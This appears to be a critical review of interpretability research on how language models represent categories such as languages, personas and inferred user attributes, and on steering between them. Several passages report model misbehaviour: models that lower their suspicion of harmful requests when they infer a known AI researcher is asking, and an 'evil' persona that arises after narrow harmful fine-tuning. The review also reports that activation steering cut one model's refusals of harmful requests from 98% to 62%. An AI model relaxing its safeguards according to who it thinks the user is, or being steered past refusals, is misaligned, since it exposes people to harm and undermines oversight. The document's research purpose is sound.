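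The rescaling creates a further problem. Let λₐ be the average squared difference between a persona and its neighbours along direction a. The method divides squared differences along that direction by λₐ, apart from a tiny constant. Averaged over a persona's neighbours, the squared length of a link is then

Σₐ λₐ/λₐ = d,

where d is the estimated dimension. The average is the same for every persona, however spread out its neighbours are. Links between dense and sparse areas still come out longer, because the method averages the lengths measured from both ends, but elsewhere the distance is close to a count of steps. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (2012) found that counting steps in such graphs can badly distort the shape of a surface.

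Xu and colleagues also measured curvature directly, using Ollivier–Ricci curvature. To calculate it for a link between two points, they divide the average distance needed to move one point's neighbours onto the other's by the length of the link, then subtract the result from 1. They found positive values around professional personas, which form dense clusters, and negative values around fictional characters, which are more isolated.

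Flat clusters also produce this pattern. Suppose two tight clumps of ten dots each are drawn on a sheet of paper, with links between all the dots within each clump and one link between the clumps. If every link has length 1, a typical link inside a clump has a curvature of 0.89 and the link between the clumps has a curvature of −1.6, even though the sheet is flat. *On the Relation between Graph Ricci Curvature and Community Structure* (2024) describes the same tendency in networks generally, and researchers use it to detect clusters, according to *A roadmap for curvature-based geometric data analysis and learning* (2025).

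Xu and colleagues checked whether uneven density explained the result, and found that the differences between types of persona persisted among points of similar density. But two points can have equally close neighbours and still differ in whether those neighbours are close to one another, so this check doesn't rule out flat clusters. A better check would run the whole method on artificial clusters in a flat space, with the same sizes and spreads as the real ones, to see whether the graph still beats straight-line distance.

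The improvement was largest, at 11.7 points on Llama, for the quarter of pairs where the geodesic was longest relative to the straight line. This is weaker support for curvature than it seems, because a better distance will show its advantage mainly where it disagrees with the straight-line distance.

### Steering along the graph

Xu and colleagues also used the graph to move a model gradually from one persona to another. They compared several routes at ten intermediate points. Coherence is the average similarity among a model's replies at the same point, and smoothness is the share of steps on which its personality scores move towards the target. For the Llama pairs whose geodesics deviated most from a straight line, the results were:

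| Route | Coherence | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Circular arc | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Graph, from persona to persona | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Graph, smoothed into a curve | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Human raters also found the smoothed route more natural, giving it 3.82 out of 5 against 3.41 for the straight line. For pairs with little deviation, they rated the two routes almost the same.

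In one example, the researchers steered the model from a conflict-averse pediatrician persona to a confrontational trial lawyer persona and asked how it would respond to public criticism. Halfway along the straight line, its answer was to "both appreciate and challenge the criticism". At the midpoint of the path along the graph, its answer was to calmly acknowledge the valid points and ask for a later meeting to present evidence.

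The second answer is more coherent, but explaining this doesn't require a curved surface. The graph route passes through or near other personas from the collection, and one of those may be a diplomatic professional. Similarly, a route from Portuguese to Italian could go through Spanish, and the text would be coherent at each stop even if the languages formed a flat simplex. The straight-line answer combines the two attitudes, which is what we would expect at the midpoint of a flat simplex. Jumping from persona to persona without smoothing already produced 9 of the 14 points of coherence gain.

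The evidence for curved representations of beliefs about numbers was stronger because the researchers knew the true mean and spread behind every list. Personas have no such agreed scale, and Sarfati and colleagues note that continuous parameters are harder to identify in natural language.

### Separate regions of persona space

Personas could overlap at the edges and still be discrete, if a model tends to settle into a few distinct states. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model might count as minds, proposes that persona space contains "basins of attraction", regions that a model enters easily and is hard to move out of. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three: the Assistant, an "evil" persona that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples such as insecure code, and a persona that claims to be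 conscious. On their account, most roles, such as Charles Darwin, are shallow performances on top of one of these and have no region of their own.

The conversations that Lu and colleagues studied give mixed support for the idea of a basin. Models stayed near the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users discussed AI consciousness or emotional problems. The latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only weakly predicted how far the position had moved since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). If a basin held the model, its position should depend more on its previous position. But each message also reflects the conversation so far, so the two influences are hard to separate.

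Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen had come to describe itself as conscious. They shifted the stored information from its earlier replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the edit and a language model in all ten after it. They tried only one size of edit, so a steep gradual change could explain the result as well as a switch between two states could.

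The "evil" region may be less unified than they suggest. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that different kinds of harmful training data produced mostly distinct directions in Qwen2.5, with a partly shared component. After whitening, the cosines between these directions were positive but mostly small. This doesn't settle the question, because different directions could still lead into the same region.

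*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) gives more direct evidence of basins in activation space. It reports that later layers pull slightly altered activations back towards natural ones, and that steering works by carrying an activation across a boundary. But it tests steering only on refusal and language. Its basins also surround individual natural activations, so there could be far more basins than personas.

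The test that separated the weekdays on their circle could be adapted to personas by moving an activation in small steps from the Assistant to a role. If Beckmann and Butlin are right, activations in the later layers should jump suddenly between the Assistant and the "evil" persona, but only weakly or not at all between the Assistant and Darwin.

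## Which user: evidence that models classify the person they talk to

Researchers use the term "user model" for a language model's inferences about the person it is talking to. These may include the person's age group, gender, education, income and occupation, each of which is a categorical variable. A person has a value for every variable at once, so a network could give each variable its own small simplex, as the toy transformers did for each of several hidden processes.

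Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, found that some models can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular, recognised AI researcher. It is harder to tell whether a model sorts ordinary users into categories or only picks up associations with the words they use.

### Probes for a dashboard

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chat interface for Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B that displays what the model infers about the user and lets the user change it. For training data, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations with role-played users, and instructed the models to make each conversation reflect the user's attribute.

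They trained two kinds of one-versus-rest probe. Reading probes used the activation at the end of an added sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is". Control probes used the activation at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to answer. The researchers steered the model by adding a probe's weight vector to the activations at ten layers. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, steered the answers towards two contrasting values, and had GPT-4 match the two answers to the two kinds of user, which guessing would get right half the time.

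| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy, reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy, control probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Steering success, reading probes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Steering success, control probes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The control probes were slightly less accurate but steered better. In one example, the model first suggested direct flights to Hawaii, then claimed there were none after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low. The tests for education and socioeconomic status contrasted only the highest and lowest values, so they don't show whether steering can reach the middle one.

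In a trial with 19 people, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. All 19 had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have been right more often, about 86% of the time if the two older participants were under 65.

The dashboard mistakenly showed a male participant as female while the model was suggesting dresses to him. The probe apparently reflected what the model had inferred about the user, even though that inference was wrong.

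### What word counts can predict

*How High Is 0.6?* tests how much of the probes' accuracy the text alone can explain. It trains a classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters from the same conversations, without using a language model. This classifier reaches 0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender, 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socioeconomic status. With only the user's side of the conversation, it still reaches 0.91 to 0.98. The accuracies of all four reading probes fall within the classifier's 95% confidence intervals, and all four control probes are less accurate than the classifier.

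The critique calls the classifier's accuracy the floor, and the best accuracy possible from the full input the ceiling, which it sets to 1 here. A probe's normalised score is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For gender, the score is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, or 0.27 using unrounded values, so the reading probe recovers about a quarter of what the word counts miss. But the floor's confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so the score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.45.

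Chen and colleagues argued that the probes weren't simply picking up information from the text, because accuracy generally rose with depth. This argument is weak because the reading probes used the end of a fixed sentence. As with the probes for language, accuracy would rise once attention brought in the earlier words, even if the network only collected word counts.

The 2024 accuracies therefore can't establish that the model has a user model, but they are consistent with it having one, because a model with a perfect user model would score about the same on conversations written to reveal the answer.

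A better test used comments by 3,044 Reddit users. Without retraining, the reading probe identified gender with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and the control probe with 0.70. The critique doesn't calculate a floor for this test, but it does show that word counts transfer less well between sources. A word-count classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations identified gender in Llama's with an accuracy of only 0.76.

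The critique also does not weaken the steering results, which show that the directions affect the answers. But a vector that only makes words associated with women more likely could also lead GPT-4 to match the answers correctly.

### The model's own answers as labels

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts instead of role-played users. They asked the model itself multiple-choice questions about each user, averaged its answers over several wordings and orders of the options, and used the results as labels. The questions covered 13 attributes with 44 values in total, including six continents, five political orientations, three income levels and six emotional states. Other attributes included the user's trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, and intent (benign or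 adversarial).

They then trained a compact user vector while keeping the language model itself fixed:

1. Run the model on a conversation and take the activation h at the last token of one layer.
2. Compress it with a matrix A into a vector v = Ah of 128 numbers.
3. Give a second copy of the model a question about the user, but not the conversation. Use a matrix B to turn v back into a full-sized vector, and add it to the copy's activation.
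4. Adjust A and B until the copy's answers resemble those the model gives when it can see the conversation.

All the second copy's information about the user has to pass through v. The researchers trained multinomial probes on v and on the full activation to predict the model's most likely answer for each attribute. They also steered with both, as described below:

| Model | Probe accuracy: v | Full activation | Random vector | Answers flipped: v | Full activation | Random vector |
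|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Compressing the activation by a factor of 32 lowers accuracy by only three or four points. However, the baseline is a random vector rather than a text classifier, so the word-count objection applies to these probes too.

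Transfer to different wording is stronger evidence. The researchers tested the probes on prompts that opened with a direct statement such as "I don't have much money". Probes trained on the full activations from natural conversations had a macro-F1 score of 0.58 to 0.72, compared with 0.34 for guessing. Macro-F1 gives rare values as much weight as common ones.

Probes trained on the direct statements scored 0.98 or more on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues conclude that stated and inferred attributes can have quite different representations. But each value had only four phrasings, which appeared in both the training and test data, so these probes may simply have learned to recognise particular sentences.

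### Which attributes steering can change

To steer from a source value to a target value, Holmov and colleagues took the difference between the mean user vectors for the two values, scaled it to length one, and added it through B at various strengths. They did this for 86 of the 130 source–target pairs that the 44 values allow, presumably because some were too rare to include.

Steering worked best on trust in AI and tolerance of its errors, flipping 86 to 100% of the answers in all three models. The inferred complexity of the user's reasoning flipped 100% of the time in Llama, but only 55% in Qwen and 60% in OLMo. Continent was the hardest to change in Qwen (18%) and OLMo (32%), although it reached 75% in Llama. Holmov and colleagues suggest that a single difference vector is a poor approximation for an attribute with six classes. But if the class means form a regular simplex, the difference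 vector between two of them leads from one to the other, however many classes there are. Uneven spacing is another possible explanation. If the mean for North America lay beyond Europe's on the way from Asia, a long step towards Europe would end up in North America.

The researchers tried steps up to about twice the average length of an activation in Llama and OLMo, and used the most effective length for each pair. For ordered values such as low, middle and high income, a step towards "middle" could easily overshoot. The study reports flip rates by attribute rather than by pair, so readers can't check whether middle values were harder to reach.

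The advantage of v over the full activation is also less surprising because training optimised B to change the answers to these same multiple-choice questions. The edit was not very selective either. In Llama, steering one attribute flipped the answers about the other attributes 37% of the time on average. If every attribute had its own orthogonal subspace, those answers should hardly have changed.

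Four of the attributes seem to share one direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 between the vectors from adversarial to benign intent, sceptical to trusting, low to high error tolerance, and hostile to conversational style. Holmov and colleagues suggest that the models use this axis to classify users and adjust their safety behaviour. A simpler explanation may be that all four vectors mainly separate adversarial prompts, which made up over half the training data, from ordinary chat.

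Refusals are a better test of whether the model uses this direction, because they were not used in the training. Steering Llama from adversarial towards benign intent lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Steering along gender or random directions lowered it to 87%, so the intent direction accounts for about 25 points of the drop. But this direction might represent how harmful the request is rather than what kind of person is making it.

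### Matched conversations

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measured film recommendations, which are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice questions about the user. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in cues to race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. In five models, they compared how much the cues changed the activations with how much they changed the recommended films. The correlation was as high as 0.87. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations in every model, while cues suggesting a White user changed them in none.

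When a conversation contained cues to two attributes, the activations changed by roughly the sum of the changes that each attribute's cues produced alone, as expected if each attribute had its own subspace. The recommendations changed by 28 to 38% less than the sum of their separate changes. Removing a cue's direction from the activations could suppress the cue's effect, often better than telling the model to ignore demographics. But removing one attribute's influence without disturbing another's worked only for some models and attributes.

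This is good evidence that the directions affect related answers. It is weaker evidence for a user model, because a mention of Kwanzaa could lead to films about Black culture through the topic alone. A larger difference between two texts would also tend to change both the activations and the films more.

### Tracing an inference to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributed to the model's guess of a user's gender, instead of training a probe. In their prompts, the user mentions a habit, such as lifting heavy weights, and asks for a made-up Wikipedia infobox about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to the gender field, so that the model had to state its guess next.

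Some neurons contributed mainly to one value. One neuron at layer 24 perfectly separated the "male" cases from the rest, contributing 5.2% of the output score in those cases and 1.0% in the others. Another, at layer 20, almost perfectly separated the "non-binary" cases, and its automatically generated description was about LGBTQ+ identities. The best neuron for "female" was less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.90.

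These neurons help produce the stated guess, which probe accuracy alone couldn't show. But the set-up forces the model to guess, and this case study includes no steering. Good separation is also weak evidence here. Seven of the neurons listed for "non-binary" are active on every prompt, and Arora and colleagues had excluded them from their other circuits for that reason. Six of the seven separated the "non-binary" cases almost perfectly by contributing less to them, perhaps because those prompts differed in some other way.

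Arora and colleagues add that the model doesn't store its inferences at a fixed token, which makes them hard to read. A probe at the last token could therefore miss an inference that the model retrieves only when a question requires it.

### Data that could settle the question

A decisive test needs conversations in which word counts don't reveal the user's attribute. "I'm a nurse and my husband is a plumber" and "I'm a plumber and my husband is a nurse" contain the same words, but the user has a different occupation in each. A classifier that counts single words can't distinguish them. If a probe can, the model must have encoded which occupation belongs to the user.

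Researchers can also train a probe on one kind of cue, test it on another, and compare it with a text classifier trained and tested the same way. *How High Is 0.6?* shows that this test can be informative for a different variable, the truth of a statement. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations scored 0.97, while the text classifier scored 0.49, no better than chance.

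Interventions should then change related answers that weren't used to find the direction. Changing the user's inferred occupation from nurse to plumber should affect advice about work shoes, insurance and training courses. It should not affect advice for the user's husband, whereas a vector that merely promotes words about plumbing would change that advice too.

### Ages and occupations

Researchers know very little about how the values of a user attribute are arranged in a model's activations. Age groups have an order, so their means might lie along a line or a curve. Occupations have no single order and might form an irregular simplex, with nurses closer to doctors than to plumbers. None of these studies measures the distances between the class means of one attribute. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Holmov and colleagues trained probes for occupation.

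The high accuracy for age doesn't show how the age groups are arranged, because choosing the highest of four one-versus-rest scores can work even if the groups form tight clusters in a row. Holmov and colleagues found that a rotation could partly match user vectors from different models. The rotation carried one model's inference over to another in 53 to 54% of the cases where they disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. But if all the class means were equally far apart in both models, a rotation could match them perfectly, so this result is weak evidence about which values are close together.

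Their steering vectors could directly test whether low, middle and high income lie in order on a line or form a regular simplex. The vectors from low to middle and from low to high would point the same way on a line, but meet at 60 degrees in a simplex.

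## Searching for categories without labels

The studies of languages, personas and users all began with values the researchers had chosen, so they couldn't find categories nobody had thought of. A search without labels starts from the activations alone, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

### One latent per value

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation by a constant vector plus a weighted sum of its latents' directions. In the standard version, latent i has the strength

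aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

so it is a one-versus-rest probe whose score also serves as its strength. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength, which keeps most latents at zero.

Suppose a model represents English, French and German as the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance one from the centre. A natural dictionary has one latent pointing at each corner. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and the penalty favours the smallest strengths that work:

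| State of the model | Weights (English, French, German) | Latent strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of English | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Even between English and French | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Leaning towards English | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.1, 0) |
| No idea | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (0, 0, 0) |

Sharing the missing 0.6 equally among the three latents recovers the weights in the third row, but this requires knowing that the latents form a group. The dictionary doesn't mark them as one, and it allows English and French to both have strength 1, which would put the activation outside the triangle.

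A mixture that occurs often may get its own latent. The point halfway between English and French is 0.5 from the centre. The two language latents reproduce it with a total strength of 1, while a single latent pointing at it needs a strength of only 0.5. The penalty therefore favours an extra latent for "English or French", which makes the mixture look like another value.

Latents in real dictionaries match categories less cleanly. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, using a token's first letter as the variable. For each letter, they took the most selective latent active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. This latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

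They also proved that several latents together can isolate a class that no single latent can, provided the convex hull of the class contains no members of other classes. In a two-dimensional example with a class surrounded by others, the best single latent had an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.405, while seven latents combined reached 0.887. Failing to find a single latent for a category is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the category.

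### Curved variables in pieces

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a dictionary can represent a curved variable. In "capture", a few latents span the flat space that contains the curve, and the same few are active everywhere on it. In "shattering", each latent covers its own stretch of the curve. "Dilution" lies in between, with many overlapping latents. Five types of autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. When the variable was the calendar year, some latents were active for one year in every ten, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

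*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that the usual penalty drives dictionaries towards such pieces. On a circle of radius one with two perpendicular latents, reconstructing a point at 45 degrees to both takes a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A latent pointing straight at the point needs a strength of only 1. Adding latents therefore keeps lowering the penalty until they cover the circle densely. It takes 32 latents to come within 0.1 of every point using one latent at a time, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

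The proof assumes that the variable fills a continuous patch of its subspace. A variable with K separate states needs at most K latents, so a dictionary with one latent per weekday may reflect the seven clusters that Gupta and colleagues found, rather than a continuous circle split into pieces.

### Which latents belong together?

Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, which worked for weekdays and months. This method would fail for the language triangle because its directions are 120 degrees apart. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Measuring similarity of direction did not recover the three groups, but measuring which latents are active together did.

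One of the successful measures assigns a coupling to every pair of latents. The coupling is positive if the two are active together more often than their own frequencies and the other latents explain, and negative if they are active together less often. Strong negative couplings within a group are a sign of mutual exclusion, which the dictionary alone does not show. But a shattered curve also produces them, and unrelated topics that rarely appear in the same text could too.

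Testing whether rare latents exclude each other also takes a lot of data. Two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in 1,000 should both be active on about one token in a million. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, they would usually not overlap at all, just like two latents that exclude each other.

### A search for simplices in Gemma

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B for simplices like the belief states in small trained transformers. The search had four steps:

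1. Take the 16,384 latents of a published autoencoder for layer 20 and cluster their directions, so that each cluster lies close to a subspace with few dimensions. Do this once with 512 clusters and once with 768.
2. Run web text through the model. At each token, add up the contributions of one cluster's latents and ignore all the others.
3. Fit a simplex to the resulting points with AANet, a neural network that finds extreme points and gives every other point barycentric coordinates between them. Try two to seven corners and choose the number after which the error stops falling quickly.
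4. Keep the clusters that best fit a simplex with at least three corners.

This left 13 candidates with 4 to 26 latents each. Eleven were triangles and two were tetrahedra.

Clustering by subspace suits the language triangle better than clustering by similarity, because the triangle's three directions lie in one plane. But if the three languages have directions perpendicular to each other, their latents are no closer to a common plane than any other three perpendicular latents, so there is no basis for grouping them in the first step.

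For comparison, Levinson randomly assigned the latents to groups of the same sizes as the real clusters. Three of these random groups passed the same screening, compared with 13 of the real clusters. Levinson takes the difference as a sign of real structure, but the method produces some of it, because the first step selects directions that share a subspace and random assignment does not.

Levinson also tested the method on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once. It found a separate cluster for each process, with R² between 0.31 and 0.89. The search used no labels, but these figures come from the settings whose results best matched the known answer.

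### The tiling artifact

AANet will fit corners to almost any cloud of points. Suppose a cluster has one latent for recipes, one for contracts and one for computer code. The fitted triangle would have a latent at each corner even if the model never represents a mixture of the three. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact, because the latents cover different regions like tiles.

If the barycentric coordinates describe a real mixture, they should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent does. To test this, Levinson took the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most and fitted linear models to predict each token's log-probability, first from the coordinates and then from each latent separately. The coordinates count as better for a token if their R² on held-out data is higher than that of the best latent. Levinson ran the test separately on texts near the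 corners and texts in the interior of the simplex.

Levinson also steered the model towards each corner and had another model judge whether the continuation matched the corner's description. This was possible only for clusters whose corners had recognisable descriptions. The results were:

| Cluster, by Levinson's description | Latents | Tokens won near corners | Tokens won in interior | Steering score |
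|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Simple, formal and complex syntax | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| Function words, nouns, predicates | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| Simple, third-person formal, instructional | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| Third, first and second person | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Eight other candidates | 4–26 | 0–20% | 0–16% | 0.118–0.356 (seven tested) |
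| Three null clusters | 17–51 | 0–22% | 0% | 0.150–0.358 |

Five of the 13 candidates had a significant advantage on at least one set of texts, and two had it on both. The steering scores are less informative, because the best null cluster scored higher than every candidate except the one for grammatical person. Each score is also the best of nine combinations of strength and duration.

The paper is inconsistent about the null clusters. The caption of its results table mentions one that passes in the interior, but the table's rows and the main text show none. For two null clusters, the winning share near the corners also differs between tables (6% against 2%, and 22% against 16%). None of these shares is close to passing, so the count of five against zero is probably correct, but the caption needs correcting.

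### Two numbers against one

Levinson's conclusion that the test rules out tiling for the five clusters is too strong, because the test compares a triangle's two independent coordinates with a single latent. Suppose three latents are never active together, each is active a third of the time, and a token's log-probability is −1, −2 or −3 depending on which one is active. The coordinates predict the log-probability perfectly, while the best single latent has an R² of only 0.75, so the cluster would pass the test without containing any mixtures. A fairer test would compare the coordinates with the best pair of latents, or with all the cluster's latents together.

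The cluster for grammatical person looks much like this example. Near each corner, a different latent supplies at least 97% of the cluster's activity. The coordinates outperform the best latent near the corners, but in the interior, where mixtures should be, their average R² is −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best latent.

Its interpretation is also doubtful. Automatic descriptions of the three main latents mention programming, charities and conversational phrases, not grammatical person. The judge recognised the second-person corner in only 6.9% of texts, even though 78% of the texts near any corner were near that one. Steering between the third-person and first-person corners succeeded 67% of the time in one direction and 43% in the other. This is some evidence for a contrast between two values, but little evidence for a triangle.

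The clusters that pass in the interior are better candidates. For function words, nouns and predicates, the coordinates had an average R² of 0.441, compared with 0.307 for the best latent. But two latents that vary independently in strength could also produce such a result. In the syntax cluster, one latent supplies nearly all the activity at two of the three corners, so those corners may differ only in how active that latent is.

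The p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, make the evidence look stronger than it is. The test gives its lowest possible value whenever the coordinates do better on all 50 tokens. It also treats the tokens as independent, although their log-probabilities come from the same texts and the same two coordinates.

Three null clusters are too few for a firm comparison. If the five passes had been assigned at random among the 16 clusters, all five would have gone to real clusters 29% of the time. Most of the null clusters were also larger, which made them less likely to pass, because the best of 51 latents is harder to beat than the best of six.

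### Dictionaries with groups built in

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware autoencoder learns groups directly instead of assembling them afterwards, by replacing each latent's direction with a small set of directions. For each activation, it keeps the few groups with the largest overall strength and sets the others to zero. It doesn't penalise the individual strengths within a group, which removes the incentive to split a feature. A separate penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

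In GPT-2, one group of six directions responded to days, months, years and seasons. Engels and colleagues had found days, months and years alone spread over 35 latents. When trained on the same data as standard dictionaries, the new design had the lowest rate of "absorption" (4.6%, against 11.4% for the next best), a fault in which a general latent stays inactive and a more specific one activates in its place. Its reconstructions were slightly worse.

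However, the group for time words combines several variables, since a date can include both a weekday and a month. The group's activity shows that the text mentions a time, but the position within the group encodes which one, and Dalili and Mahdavi still have to interpret that position largely by hand. A group for languages could likewise contain the whole triangle, but nothing would keep the activation inside the triangle.

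Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, build in exclusivity instead. They divide activation space into 1,000 to 32,000 overlapping bell-shaped regions, each with a centre μₖ and ten directions of its own, the columns of Wₖ. An activation in region k is

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where z gives its position within the region. The method also gives each activation a set of weights over the regions, which sum to one.

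The resulting descriptions are much shorter than a standard dictionary's. The parts that the judges found interpretable made up 96% of a description by length, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. The two figures use different criteria, so the gap may be exaggerated. In Gemma 2 2B, the centres alone isolated which continent, country or language the model associates with a named entity about as well as the centres and offsets together. This suggests that the values of these variables correspond to different regions. But for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the offsets.

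The weights over regions look like barycentric coordinates, but they give the probability that an activation belongs to each region, not the probability the model assigns to each category. For example, two equally common regions on a line might be centred at 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. An activation at 0.55 is nearly an even mixture of the centres, but the second region gets a weight of 99.3%, so the method would tend to hide a belief simplex.

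Regions aren't grouped by variable either. Neighbouring regions often share a theme, such as emotions, but covering every combination of four languages and 1,000 topics could take 4,000 regions, unless the offsets represent either language or topic. Huang and Hahn's neighbour distance minimisation does separate variables into subspaces, but those subspaces were too large to isolate a triangle.

### Mixtures with a known answer

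The evidence that large models hold true mixtures over discrete states is weak for natural text. It rests largely on Levinson's five clusters, and all five could arise without mixtures. The evidence is better for artificial sequences, where researchers can calculate the correct belief.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models, including Qwen3.5 9B, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to work out each process from the prompt. After enough letters, a linear map recovered the correct belief from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

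Part of that accuracy doesn't depend on the hidden process. Sequences whose letters were drawn independently, or depended only on the previous letter, also gave surprisingly high R² in three of the four families of processes. The true sequences usually gave a higher R², and the gap tended to be larger where the theory predicted a larger one.

Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with one from another sequence. In the later layers, this moved the predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting an unrelated belief did not. But the next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the edit may have worked only by changing those probabilities. The study is good evidence that large models can represent mixtures over discrete states, but it doesn't establish that they use more of the mixture than they need to predict the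 next letter.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated latents. At each token, the active latent had a 5% chance of switching to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the ideal belief about the active latent with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text where the active latent could switch to any of the others, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the active latent in the recent words, and little from knowing the order of the ring.

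The ring also appeared faintly in the class means. Jerpelea measured the means only on tokens before the first switch, so that traces of the previous state couldn't create a ring by themselves. A circle in the correct order explained 38% of the variation among the eight means, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. But the average over all orders is necessarily 2/7, or about 29%.

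Levinson argues that progress now depends on texts in which the state at each position is known, and Jerpelea's corpus provides them. Running Levinson's search on the small transformer, with the limit raised from seven corners to eight, would show whether the search can find the planted variable and how many false simplices it returns.

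## Steering a model from one category to another

Suppose a model represents English, French, German and Russian as four orthogonal vectors of length one, and a researcher wants to turn an English activation into a French one. The researcher could add a French-against-the-rest vector, which is the French mean minus the average of the other three means. At strength s, this raises the French component from 0 to s and lowers each of the others by s/3. English falls from 1 to 1 − s/3, so the French component becomes larger than the English one only if s is above 0.75. At strength 1, two thirds of the English component remains, and the German and Russian components are −1/3.

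Adding the French mean minus the English mean to an activation produces exactly the French representation only if the text was in English. If the text was in German, the same edit leaves German and French both at 1 and English at −1.

A researcher who doesn't know the source language can overwrite the language component instead of adding to it:

h′ = h + P(μ − h),

where μ is the French mean and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the differences between the class means. At strength 1, the three edits give these components, in the order English, French, German, Russian:

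| Edit | Starting from English | Starting from German |
|---|---|---|
| French minus the average of the rest | (2/3, 1, −1/3, −1/3) | (−1/3, 1, 2/3, −1/3) |
| French minus English | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Overwrite with French | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

With only two languages, "French against the rest" and "French minus English" are the same vector, so the problem doesn't arise for binary concepts. With K values, steering at strength 1 leaves (K − 2)/(K − 1) of the source, so the problem gets worse as K grows. For 32 languages, 97% of the source remains.

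A stronger push helps only partly. At strength 1.5, French leads English by 1, as it does in a real French text, but it leads German and Russian by 2. English also stays ahead of German and Russian by 1 at every strength.

Averaging target-minus-source vectors has the same problem, because the average over all possible sources is the one-versus-rest vector. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) uses such averages to steer from any of five words, such as "treasury" or "lender", to a target such as "bank". If the six words were orthogonal, adding the average at strength 1 would leave 80% of the source word. The separate vectors have pairwise cosines of about 0.3 to 0.4, lower than the 0.5 of a regular simplex, so their average represents each of them even less well.

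Overwriting the activation along the language directions also erases some of the information about a text's topic if the topic shifts the activation along those directions.

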